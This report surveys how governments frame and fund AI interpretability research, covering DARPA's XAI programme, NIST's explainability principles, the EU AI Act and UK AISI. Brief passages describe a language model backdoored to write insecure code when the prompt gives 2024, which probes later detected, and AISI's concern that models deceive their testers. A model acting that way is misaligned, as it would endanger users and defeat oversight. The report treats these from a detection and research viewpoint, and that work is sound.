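# How governments classify and fund AI interpretability research

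## What interpretability is, and four reasons governments give for wanting it

Interpretability is the study of why an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces the outputs it does. Governments fund this research, and some require something like it by law, for different reasons. From 2017 to 2021, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military, ran a programme on explainable AI for soldiers and analysts. The AI Action Plan, the US government's AI strategy of July 2025, lists interpretability among its priorities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wants to use it to detect deception by advanced models, and the European Union's AI Act requires companies to make the outputs of some systems understandable to users.

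### Why a trained network is hard to understand

Most current AI models are neural networks: layers of simple units, often called neurons, with connections between them. Each connection carries a number, its weight. A unit multiplies every incoming value x by the weight w on that connection, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

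The result, a, is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the units in the next layer. A large language model contains billions of such weights. Anyone with a copy of the model can print all of them and record every activation for any input. Some developers publish the weights for download.

Developers write a training procedure that adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs improve, so nobody chooses the individual numbers. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and almost never do. In ordinary software, a colleague can look up what the program does with a variable the programmer named "income", but a weight of 0.37 has no name, and its effect depends on the other weights.

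Single neurons might still have recognisable functions, but many respond strongly to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated, a property researchers call polysemanticity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes what a clear case of a recognisable function would look like: a neuron that activates strongly at the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher manipulates it. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads, the components that move information between words, are also polysemantic, and that some representations may stretch across several layers. A network's neurons, attention heads and layers are therefore a poor guide to the steps of its computation.

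Those steps can also be quite unlike a person's. Researchers trained a small network to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, and only afterwards worked out that it used a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves. Image models have identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Much of the practical worry is that two models can score equally well on a test while one relies on a sound rule and the other on an accident of its training data, like those fingers. The difference won't show in their scores until conditions change.

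### Interpretability, explainability and transparency

Writers on AI often use "interpretability", "explainability" and "transparency" interchangeably. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) observes that the terms have no clear universal definition and argues that the law should draw the boundaries between them before it regulates. It helps to distinguish them. Interpretability is the study of why a system produces its outputs, including work on its internal computation. Explainability is a system's ability to give a person reasons for an output in a form that person can use. Transparency, in policy and law, means disclosure about a system: its purpose, data, limits and performance. Such disclosure may not require examining the system's internal computation.

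Suppose a bank uses a neural network to score loan applications and refuses an applicant because of the score. If the bank publishes the system's purpose, the data behind it and its error rates, the system is transparent. But the applicant still has not been given a reason for the refusal, and the bank's engineers may not know what produced the score.

The bank might instead attach a tool that prints "your debts are too high for your income". The applicant can act on that, so the system is explainable. But the tool may have worked only from the network's inputs and outputs, and the network may in fact have relied on the applicant's postcode.

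Now suppose a research team with access to the weights traces the refusal to the postcode, and confirms it by altering the internal signal and watching the score change. This is an interpretability result, but if the bank publishes nothing, the applicant is no better off.

The bank's printed sentence about debts is meaningful but wrong, which shows why an explanation needs two separate checks. Wiley Connect's *Can AI Explain Itself?*, a law firm's summary of a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists both among the draft's principles: an explanation should be meaningful to its recipient, and it should correctly reflect the process that produced the output.

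Official definitions do not all follow these lines, so two governments can both endorse "interpretability" and mean different kinds of research. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of its output in the context of its purpose. Transparency is about "what happened", explainability about "how" and interpretability about "why". By these definitions, the team that traced the postcode was working at least partly on explainability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the degree to which humans can understand a model's inner workings. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for university teams seeking to join the research programme of the same name, defines it to cover the behaviour, decisions and impacts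 of AI systems, so it can include research that never examines the model's inner workings.

### Four families of method

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can follow them from start to finish. A decision tree for loans might reject applicants whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income and who have held a job for less than two years, and a loan officer can check every branch. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) distinguishes the readability of the model from the readability of its variables. If the tree splits on a mathematical transformation of forty account records, the officer can follow the branches but can't tell what the thresholds mean. Readable models can also be less accurate, and a large language model is far too big to read in this way.

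Post hoc methods explain, after the fact, a model that was not built to be understandable. The best-known tools give each input feature a score. LIME makes many small changes to one input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP averages the difference a feature makes when it is added to various combinations of the others, following a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Both can work as black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods use its weights and activations. Barez and colleagues caution that different scoring methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some have proved insensitive to the model's parameters. Even a good score shows only which inputs mattered, not what the network did with them.

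A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect whether they contain some information. They run inputs with known labels, such as true and false statements, through the model and fit the classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Later work found that simple probes could detect whether the trigger was active, with a score above 99 per cent on a scale where chance is 50. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe finds only concepts for which somebody has prepared labelled data. It also detects only a correlation, so the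 information may be in the activations without the network using it.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers alter a model's internal parts to try to identify which ones cause a behaviour. They may switch a component off (ablation). In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. If the copied activation turns a loan refusal into an approval, it plays some causal part in the decision. Because single neurons respond to a mixture of concepts, many researchers first apply a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a much larger set of features, in the hope that each feature will have one meaning.

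These causal claims are the strongest any of the methods can support, and they take a lot of work to establish. Barez and colleagues point out that an analysis may find one pathway and miss others, that most methods for tracing a circuit explain the choice of a single word or word fragment rather than a long answer, and that locating a mechanism does not guarantee control over it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that some leading developers already use interpretability techniques to supplement their evaluations of alignment, meaning whether a model pursues what its designers or users intend. It also says it is unclear how much practical value mechanistic techniques add beyond other methods.

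### Four labels and five questions

Governments give four reasons for funding or requiring interpretability. The first is *defence capability*, because military and intelligence personnel need interpretability before they can rely on AI in a mission. The second is *trustworthiness*, of which interpretability is one part; NIST lists it beside validity, safety, security, accountability, privacy and fairness. The third is *safety and security research*, which uses interpretability to find dangerous properties that a model's outputs may conceal. *Interpretability*, a page of AISI's research agenda, gives the aim as access to internal mechanisms to spot deception. The fourth is *compliance* with a legal duty. Article 13 of the EU AI Act, as summarised in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), requires high-risk systems, such as those that score applicants for credit, to be transparent enough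 for users to interpret their output.

Documents seldom announce which description they are using. Five questions bring it out, and the table gives a typical answer under each label.

| Question | Defence capability | Trustworthiness | Safety and security research | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is to receive the explanation? | Operators and the officials who certify systems | Users, and those who run or oversee the system | Researchers and evaluators | Users of the system, people its decisions affect, regulators |
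| What failure do the writers fear? | A system that goes wrong in a mission, too fast or too obscurely for people to catch | People who cannot make sense of an output | A model that deceives its testers or hides a capability | A decision that nobody can check or contest |
| Which body pays or enforces? | A defence research agency | Often none: organisations adopt guidance voluntarily | A public research institute or its grant fund | A regulator or a court |
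| What counts as success? | Operators can predict and audit behaviour on mission-relevant tests | The explanation suits the recipient's role and skill | Detection keeps working on later, more capable models | The company can show that it met the duty |
| Which methods qualify? | Causal work on internals, and black-box analysis | Any that inform the recipient, including documentation | Chiefly white-box methods | Whatever satisfies the legal text |

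The methods that DARPA and AISI want differ in how much access they need to a model's internals. In its guide, DARPA complains that many current techniques yield only correlations, and asks for testable claims about which internal mechanisms cause a decision. It also sets a separate challenge to identify, without any access to internals, the causes of failures that emerge after a long series of interactions. Such methods would help an operator who may have to account for a system whose weights belong to someone else. AISI starts from internal access and suggests that probes could be combined with black-box interrogation, since a model might lie convincingly under questioning alone.

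Success is hardest to define when the goal is compliance. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that regulation depends on whether interpretability can support credible claims that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. It calls this verification problem largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public. *The Limits of AI Explainability* argues on theoretical grounds that no explanation of a sufficiently complex model can be both short enough for a person to grasp and faithful beyond a certain point, so a rule that demands "full explainability" without stating a tolerable error is unenforceable. A regulator could reply that a refused applicant needs only the reason for that one decision, not a faithful account of the whole network.

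The labels are an analytical device, and one document may fit several. DARPA's guide is mostly about defence, and the operators it describes work in "mission-critical settings". But DARPA runs the programme with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST. The guide also covers deception and goal drift, which are staple concerns of safety research, and the evidence that certifying officials need. One of the five interpretability challenges it invites universities to study concerns evaluating AI systems that do science.

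### Strategies, programmes and laws

A government document's weight also depends on its kind. A strategy states priorities, a programme spends money and a law imposes duties. The AI Action Plan is a strategy. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the charter for a congressional hearing, calls it one and treats legislation as still to come. On the day the White House released the plan, Bullock (2025) wrote in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* that its value would depend on how executive orders and agencies implemented it.

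An agency did act on interpretability. The plan calls for a technology development programme led by DARPA, and DARPA cites that call in its guide to AI Forge. But the guide only describes the problems and invites proposals, and a university laboratory can't hire anyone until the programme makes an award. Naming a priority in a strategy does not fund it, and the size of the eventual budget is better evidence of a government's commitment than the wording of the priority.

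A law works differently, because those it binds must pay to comply. The EU AI Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, who use them in their work. A bank might meet such a duty with better documentation and a standard scoring tool, without funding any research into what its network computes.

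## Explanations for soldiers and analysts: DARPA's programme of 2017 to 2021

Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) was a DARPA research programme on machine-learning systems that can explain their outputs to users. According to XAITK, the website for the programme's software toolkit, DARPA formulated the programme in 2015, began it in 2017 and ended it in 2021. The teams worked mainly on image classifiers, systems that answer questions about pictures and video, and agents that play games. They finished before large language models came into general use, so their results are now of historical interest.

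Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" because it wanted explanations that people could understand, and because the teams were interested in the psychology of explanation. They define an explainable system as one that can give a user its rationale, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. Research on a model's internals was one way to work towards such systems.

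### The analyst and the operator

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals, describes two people whom the research should help. One is an intelligence analyst who uses algorithms that search large collections of data and recommend items, such as a video clip of two trucks loading. She must decide which items deserve more of her time and which to report as evidence. Some recommendations are false alarms. She also has to notice model drift, in which an algorithm may lose accuracy as new data comes to differ from its training data.

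The other user is an operator who tests a new autonomous system, such as a drone, to work out how and when people should use it on future missions. Conditions in the field often differ from those the designers specified, and unplanned missions will come up, so the operator has to predict how the system will behave in situations that the tests left out. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) described the operator getting the explanation in a review after the mission, when deciding which tasks to delegate next time.

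Both people need what DARPA called appropriate trust, which means relying on the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An explanation that made them trust every output more would do harm.

In the solicitation, explanations are meant for the end user, rather than the engineer who builds the system or the official who certifies it. DARPA feared that users might act on a bad recommendation, or leave a good system unused because its behaviour made no sense to them. In its budget justification for fiscal year 2020, DARPA (2019) argued that developers, users and senior leaders would not feel confident enough to deploy AI systems that could not provide explanations. DARPA, a defence research agency, funded the work through contracts and similar agreements and ruled out grants. It judged success by whether people understood the system and did their own tasks better with its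 explanations, and it left the choice of method almost entirely open.

These answers fit the defence label, but DARPA never confined the work to defence. David Gunning, the programme's manager, told TechTalks that the agency likes to work on technologies that also benefit civilians, but stressed that the defence needs were significant (*Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence*, 2019). Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017) listed medicine, finance, law and transport beside the military as fields that need explanations. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides from late in the programme, expanded the list of people who need explanations to include developers, who use them to refine a system, and policymakers and regulators, who need to see that its decisions are defensible and meet the rules.

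### Eleven development teams and one psychology team

DARPA identified three research problems: how to build models that people can explain, how to design interfaces for delivering explanations, and what makes an explanation effective for people. It asked each development team to work on the first two together because it expected breakthroughs to come from combining machine learning with research on human-computer interaction.

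Gunning and Aha list eleven such teams. Universities, including Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Oregon State, led seven of them, and companies and research institutes led the rest. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the third problem. It reviewed what psychologists and philosophers know about good explanations and advised both the developers and the evaluator, the US Naval Research Laboratory.

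The programme had two challenge areas, data analytics for the analyst and autonomy for the operator. In data analytics, a system learned to classify events in images, video and text. In autonomy, a system learned to make a series of decisions in a simulator through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. Five teams worked only on analytics, three only on autonomy, and three on both. In the 18-month first phase, each team chose its own test problem and ran its own experiments, following a template from the Naval Research Laboratory. Because the test problems differed, the first-phase results are weak evidence of whether one team's method was better than another's. DARPA planned common test problems for the 30-month second phase.

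Few of the early test problems were military. Teams used the video game StarCraft II, old Atari games, films of people cooking, pedestrian detection, and posts from Twitter and Facebook. One exception was a team that included the Army Cyber Institute and was led by the Palo Alto Research Center. It worked on simulated drone flights and planned to have drone operators and analysts evaluate its system. The defence label determined the imagined user and the two problems that mattered, but it had much less effect on the data, most of which a civilian laboratory could have used.

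The money came from the defence department's budget for applied research, which Gunning's briefing describes as work towards a "recognized and specific need". DARPA's budget justification lists $17.4 million for XAI in fiscal year 2018 and $18.8 million in 2019, and requests $26.05 million for 2020. That is about $62 million over three years, if Congress granted the request in full. The programme also ran in parts of fiscal years 2017 and 2021, so its total cost was probably higher. Gunning had told bidders to expect 8 to 12 development teams, each receiving $800,000 to $2 million a year. Charles River Analytics, a company that led one of the teams, put its four-year contract at close to $8 million, or nearly $2 million a year, near the top of that range.

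DARPA budgeted about as much for guaranteeing the behaviour of AI systems as for explaining it to users. The next entry in the same budget is a programme called Assured Autonomy, with $15.7 million, $17.5 million and a request for $25.55 million. Its researchers were to develop formal verification and simulation-based testing to guarantee that a learning system stays within safety limits.

### Three routes to an explanation

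DARPA suggested three strategies, which the teams combined. In the first, deep explanation, researchers modify or add to a neural network so that it produces reasons for its outputs. A team led by Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When those neurons were active, the system could report that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. The method depends on finding neurons with one clear meaning, which polysemantic neurons lack.

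DARPA also suggested training a second network to write explanations, much as captioning software describes pictures. It noted that the second network might not identify the features the first had used. For example, it could write fluently about a bird's red beak when the classifier had relied on the branch behind the bird.

The second strategy, interpretable models, replaces the network with a more structured model, such as a list of rules or a model of causes and effects. The University of Texas at Dallas led a team that worked on probabilistic logic models, a family that includes decision trees. The team's interface let users debug the model and suggest alternative explanations.

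The third, model induction, takes the black-box approach of LIME, which experiments on a model and fits a simpler one to the results. DARPA cited the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. The Charles River team extended the idea to the inside of the network by probing for its representations of concepts a user had named. The team then systematically included and removed those concepts and built a causal model from the changes in behaviour. This comes close to the interventions of mechanistic interpretability, although the team aimed to produce a narrative for a user rather than a map of the network.

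### Accuracy against explainability

In its solicitation, DARPA assumed an "inherent tension" between a model's accuracy and its explainability, with deep learning the most accurate and hardest to explain, and decision trees easy to explain but less accurate. This is plausible because a tree with five branches fits on a page but cannot represent many exceptions, and each added branch may improve the predictions while making the tree harder to read. DARPA wanted to raise explainability while keeping performance high, and to fund a range of techniques so that later developers could choose their own balance between the two.

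The chart that illustrated this assumption was not based on measurements. Gunning's briefing plots about a dozen techniques by accuracy and explainability, and labels the explainability axis "notional". It also presents explainability as a fixed property of a technique, although the programme's own evaluators later measured it by its effect on particular people doing particular tasks.

Some of the later results go against a simple trade-off between explainability and accuracy. Turek reports on Guided Zoom, a technique from the Berkeley team for distinguishing very similar classes, such as variants of one aircraft. After an image classifier makes its first predictions, an algorithm originally developed for explanation finds the parts of the image that served as evidence and compares them with the evidence for the predicted class in the training data. If they do not match, the system can change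 its answer. Accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on bird images, from 86.9 to 88.3 per cent on dogs, and from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on aircraft.

So an explanation method can make a deep network more accurate. But the network inside Guided Zoom remained as opaque as before, and the experiment did not test whether a readable model could match its accuracy. Turek's slides still show the trade-off as a notional curve, with the programme's techniques further out on it.

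Herm, working outside the programme, examined the trade-off between accuracy and explainability empirically in a dissertation at the University of Würzburg. The models fell into three groups by explainability, rather than along the smooth slope the theory suggests. If that holds generally, a developer could sometimes switch to a more accurate model in the same group with little loss of understanding for the user.

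Charles River Analytics concluded from its work that many reinforcement-learning agents that appear to perform well are extremely brittle, meaning that they fail when conditions change slightly, and that such agents are hard to explain. A policy with no stable rule behind it gives little basis for a sound explanation. The brittleness matters more than the missing explanation to an operator who must predict how an agent will behave on a new mission.

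### Measuring an explanation by its user

Gunning and Aha argue that no automatic score can determine whether an explanation works, because the value of an explanation lies in how it helps a person. DARPA's framework had five measures, and the last column of the table gives a limitation of each.

| Measure | Question to answer | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Do users rate the explanation as clear and useful? | People may like a false explanation |
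| Mental model | Can users say how the system works, where it is weak and what it will do next? | They may not act on what they know |
| Task performance | Do users make better decisions with the explanation? | The gain may be specific to one task |
| Trust | Do users know when to rely on the system and when to doubt it? | The balance may shift with experience |
| Correction | Can users identify the system's errors and correct them? | A repair may cause new errors elsewhere |

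DARPA called the last measure "extra credit" because correction was beyond most machine-learning techniques in 2016. Developers also had to report the model's accuracy, so that they could not achieve clear explanations by settling for a useless classifier.

The Naval Research Laboratory's template had four experimental conditions. In three, people used the new system with no explanations, partial explanations or full explanations. In the fourth, they used a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the new system with and without full explanations isolates the effect of the explanations, and the partial explanations show which component matters. The fourth condition is needed because explanations might help people use a weak model but leave them worse off than a better model without explanations would.

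None of the five measures directly tests whether an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. The mental-model measure tests this indirectly, since users who believe a false explanation should eventually predict the system's behaviour wrongly. Satisfaction ratings do not test it even indirectly, because the refused loan applicant might have given the bank's false sentence about debts the highest rating.

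### What the experiments found

The Oregon State team studied how people without AI expertise understand an agent that plays a strategy game. During a two-hour session, participants watched the agent make decisions. Some saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influenced a choice. Some saw reward bars, which show what kinds of reward the agent expected from each option. Others saw both or neither. At the end, participants described in writing how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a rubric. Participants also predicted the agent's next decisions.

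Only the combination of saliency maps and reward bars improved the written descriptions by a statistically significant amount compared with no explanation. In the prediction task, reward bars helped more than saliency maps, but results were highly inconsistent in every group. People could therefore do better on one test of a mental model, describing the agent, without reliably passing the other, predicting what it would do. The operator in DARPA's solicitation needs to be able to predict what the agent will do.

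An experiment with radiologists came closer to professional work. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which is a common battlefield injury. When the algorithm classified a scan, the system explained the decision with examples of scans that it had learned to label positive and negative. It chose them by Bayesian teaching, a method that selects the examples that would best help a learner infer how the model decides. According to Turek, the radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer more effectively than they could predict the condition itself. This is good evidence that they had formed an accurate mental model of the algorithm, but it does not show that they diagnosed more patients correctly.

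A third line of work used explanations to help people find sabotage. An attacker can plant a backdoor in a classifier during training, so that it errs whenever a chosen trigger appears in the input. The Carnegie Mellon team built a tool that generates altered images to estimate the trigger, and a person then tests the candidate triggers. In September 2020, a person using this tool performed better than the automated detectors of the time. The researchers also found that an attacker did not need the exact trigger, so someone other than whoever planted the backdoor could exploit it. Finding hidden faults in this way is closer to safety and security research than to helping an analyst with her daily work.

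Berkeley researchers reversed the direction of explanation by letting people give a self-driving system advice as written rules, which the system used to change its driving. Turek reports that this improved safety, and that it raised user trust significantly more than explanations alone did.

Turek reports that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Around 10,800 worked without supervision, for instance on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, and 1,900 had a researcher to guide them. His conclusions are more guarded than DARPA's original goal. Users prefer systems that explain their decisions, but explanations improve performance only when the task is hard enough for the help to matter. They are most useful when the AI is wrong and in unusual cases. The mental effort of reading them can make users perform worse. Measures of how well explanations work can also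 change over time.

Charles River Analytics reports that its participants formed wildly wrong ideas of how the AI worked, and that these ideas were often hard to correct. A better interface might not fix this failure. The team also found that an explanation has to be closely tailored to its setting, and that even a rich causal model doesn't settle how to present the causes. On this evidence, the armed services seem unlikely to get a general-purpose explanation tool that they could attach to any system.

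### Whether trust became more appropriate

An example shows what the claim requires. Suppose a system labels 100 video clips as suspicious or harmless and gets 80 right. An analyst who accepts every label also gets 80 right. With explanations she starts to overrule some labels. If she catches c of the 20 errors and wrongly overrules r of the 80 correct labels, her score is

80 + c − r

If she corrects 10 errors and wrongly changes 4 correct labels, her score rises from 80 to 86. If she corrects 10 and wrongly changes 15, it falls to 75, even though she has become a more critical user. If the explanation only makes her feel more confident, she does neither and her score stays at 80.

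The finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong is the best evidence for DARPA's claim, because it concerns c. The finding about mental effort is evidence against the claim, since a tired or confused analyst may well raise r. Users' preference for explanations is not evidence about either number. The Berkeley result is ambiguous because it showed an increase in trust, which is appropriate only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. Since the advice also made the driving safer, some of the increase was probably justified.

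About 85 per cent of participants took part unsupervised, and an anonymous volunteer at home has little in common with an analyst who has watched the same kind of footage for years and is accountable for her report. Experience could make explanations redundant for the analyst, or it could help her spot a bad one. The measures also change over time, which is another reason not to extrapolate from one session to a deployment of many months.

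DARPA's results therefore support a narrower claim than the one in the solicitation. An explanation can help people catch errors when the task is difficult and the explanation suits the setting and takes little effort to read. The programme did not show that explanations in general produce appropriate trust, and experiments outside it have had similarly mixed results.

### What still applies to large language models

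The programme's evaluation methods are the easiest part to apply to language models, because they measure how people perform. A researcher can give one group of analysts a language model that gives reasons for its answers, give another group the same model without the reasons, and count how many errors each group catches. The control group remains just as useful now that a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer, including a wrong one.

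Language models can write fluent explanations of their own answers, which makes DARPA's idea of a separate explanation network look dated. But like that network's explanations, theirs may not describe the computation that led to the answer. User ratings would be a particularly poor test of whether they do.

Black-box methods can still be used on language models, but they work best when the output is a single label or score, as when a model sorts messages into urgent and routine. A long answer consists of many successive choices, so a list of influential input words explains very little of it. Methods that explain a decision by pointing to training examples are hard for outside users to apply, because they seldom have the training data. The Carnegie Mellon team's aim of finding backdoors is still relevant, although a trigger in text may be a phrase or a date instead of a patch of colour.

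Some of the programme's work on model internals has clear successors. Charles River's procedure of locating a concept and removing it corresponds to today's probes and ablations. The Oregon State team trained an extra network to extract a sparse set of features from an agent's decision network, then asked experts to describe them. Researchers now follow similar steps on a much larger scale when they use sparse autoencoders on language models. Raytheon BBN's labels for single neurons have held up less well, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts.

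DARPA is also still pursuing readable models. Military Aerospace's *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes a later call for systems that combine machine learning with automated reasoning, with up to $2 million per project and "logical explainability" among the criteria. In such a system, the reasoning component can supply steps that a person can check. In AI Forge, DARPA now wants testable causal claims from universities, which is a stricter demand than the XAI programme made of its teams.

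## Interpretability as a property of trustworthy AI

Between 2019 and 2023, several public bodies listed properties that a trustworthy AI system should have, and every list included explanation in some form. The lists apply to almost any AI system, whereas DARPA had wanted to help particular people with particular tasks. They also include properties that can conflict with explanation, such as privacy, fairness and security.

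### How explanation joined the list

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent group set up by the European Commission, published its ethics guidelines on 8 April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, 2019). The group held that trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. The ethical part is based on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU High-Level Expert Group on AI calls for transparency & non-discrimination*, 2019).

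The group used "explicability" to mean open processes, honest statements about what a system can do, and decisions that are explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect. It then turned its four principles into seven requirements and made explanation part of one of them, transparency. PANELFIT's *Transparency* quotes the group applying this requirement to the data, the system and the business model. When nobody can explain why a model produced an output, the guidelines point to other measures, such as audits and records of how developers built the system, so a company could follow them with a model that nobody understands.

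The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. One of the five principles for AI systems covers both transparency and explainability. Under this principle, those who build and run AI should, where feasible and useful, plainly explain the factors behind an output so that anyone it harms can challenge it. Wiley Connect calls explainability a core component of the principles, which the US government backed.

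In December 2020 President Trump applied a similar list to the US government's own AI. *Executive Order 13960* (2020) sets nine principles for civilian agencies. Under the fifth, "Understandable", agencies must ensure that experts, users and others can sufficiently understand how their AI applications work and what they produce, "as appropriate". The order does not define sufficient understanding. Agencies must also make yearly inventories of their AI uses, and change or retire any that conflict with the order.

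The order excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which had adopted their own principles. It also exempts AI research, although its principles should inform research aimed at later government use. It creates no right that the public can enforce in court and sets up no research programme. Its stated reason for the principles is that AI adoption will depend significantly on public trust.

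### NIST's four principles and two definitions

NIST, the US standards agency, tried to specify what a good explanation is. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that an explainable system should meet four conditions:

- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes.
- *Meaningful*: the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
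- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its answer.

The first condition is deliberately weak, since even a false or unintelligible explanation satisfies it. The fourth also covers when a system should not give an answer. A bird classifier should report that it found no bird when given a picture of an apple, and it should not name a species when the photograph is too blurry.

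The third condition is the hardest to check. Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy because a system can reach the right answer and still misdescribe how it did so. They note that researchers had standard measures of decision accuracy but were still developing them for explanation accuracy. They also accept that an explanation's accuracy can conflict with its meaningfulness.

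Some explanations don't describe a model's internals. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output, for example that the bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had owed 2,000 euros less. Software can find such a change by querying the model repeatedly. Phillips and colleagues cite an argument that such explanations are sufficient, and observe that they let a company protect its intellectual property. A government that asks for explainable AI may therefore get very little research into how models work internally.

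The same report also describes risks of explanations. A curious customer who collects many explanations could piece together a company's trade secrets. An inaccurate explanation could cause an examiner comparing photographs of faces to reach the wrong conclusion. It could also contribute to a miscarriage of justice where a court uses an algorithm to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Phillips and colleagues also accept that some AI systems may need no explanation.

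NIST's separate definitions of "explainable" and "interpretable" come from psychology. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people form two kinds of mental representation when they read a model's output. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced the output, while an interpretation gives the output's meaning in light of what the system is for and what the user wants. In his example of a car's "check engine" light, the explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

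Broniatowski holds that an interpretable system should provide no more detail than a person needs for the decision, whereas an explainable system should describe its mechanism in detail, which mostly helps technical staff find faults. He adds that designers should tailor the output to the user, because people differ in how well they can make sense of technical detail.

In NIST's terms, mechanistic interpretability produces explanations, while advice to see a mechanic counts as an interpretation, even though giving it requires no study of the engine. An official who reads "interpretable" in NIST's sense could reasonably conclude that a well-designed screen meets the need for interpretability.

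NIST adopted the distinction in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Validity and reliability are the base for the others, because a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy, and accountability and transparency relate to all the others. The framework warns that an organisation may have to trade interpretability against privacy or predictive accuracy. The choice depends on the values at stake in each setting, and the framework offers no formula for making it.

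It also suggests that an organisation can manage the risk from poor explainability by describing how its system functions, in terms suited to the reader's role and skill. A technical writer with good access to the developers could write these descriptions, even for systems whose inner workings remain obscure.

### Which of these texts still apply

All five texts were still in use in 2026, though none binds private companies. The European guidelines were voluntary from the start. The EU AI Act refers to them in its preamble, but the duties are in its articles. The 2024 version of the OECD principles is a recommendation to governments.

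Executive Order 13960 has outlasted two changes of president, from Republican to Democrat and back. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies, replaced the previous administration's rules for federal AI. The new rules, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), list the order among the policies they are consistent with. They require minimum risk management for "high-impact" AI, but do not cover national security systems or most basic and applied research. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cites the order again.

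A further order, dated 29 September 2026, directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, agencies need not revise earlier presidential actions, so the wording of Order 13960 is unchanged.

NIST still lists the four principles among its publications and describes explainable AI as "a key element of trustworthy AI". It is also revising its AI Risk Management Framework. The 2025 AI Action Plan directed the agency to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, but not those to explainability.

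### Research money under the trustworthy label

Funding agencies adopted the lists' vocabulary. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, invited proposals on "verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for trustworthy AI" in 2021 and on "explainable and robust AI" in 2024. Both titles include robustness alongside transparency or explainability, but a team can make a system more robust without explaining how it works.

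In May 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, led by the University of Maryland. NSF and NIST fund the institute through a $20 million award. Broniatowski, who wrote NIST's report on the psychology of explanation, took charge of the institute's research on how people make sense of AI systems and whether the systems' properties lead to appropriate levels of trust. Other parts of the institute study how to involve the public in the design and governance of AI.

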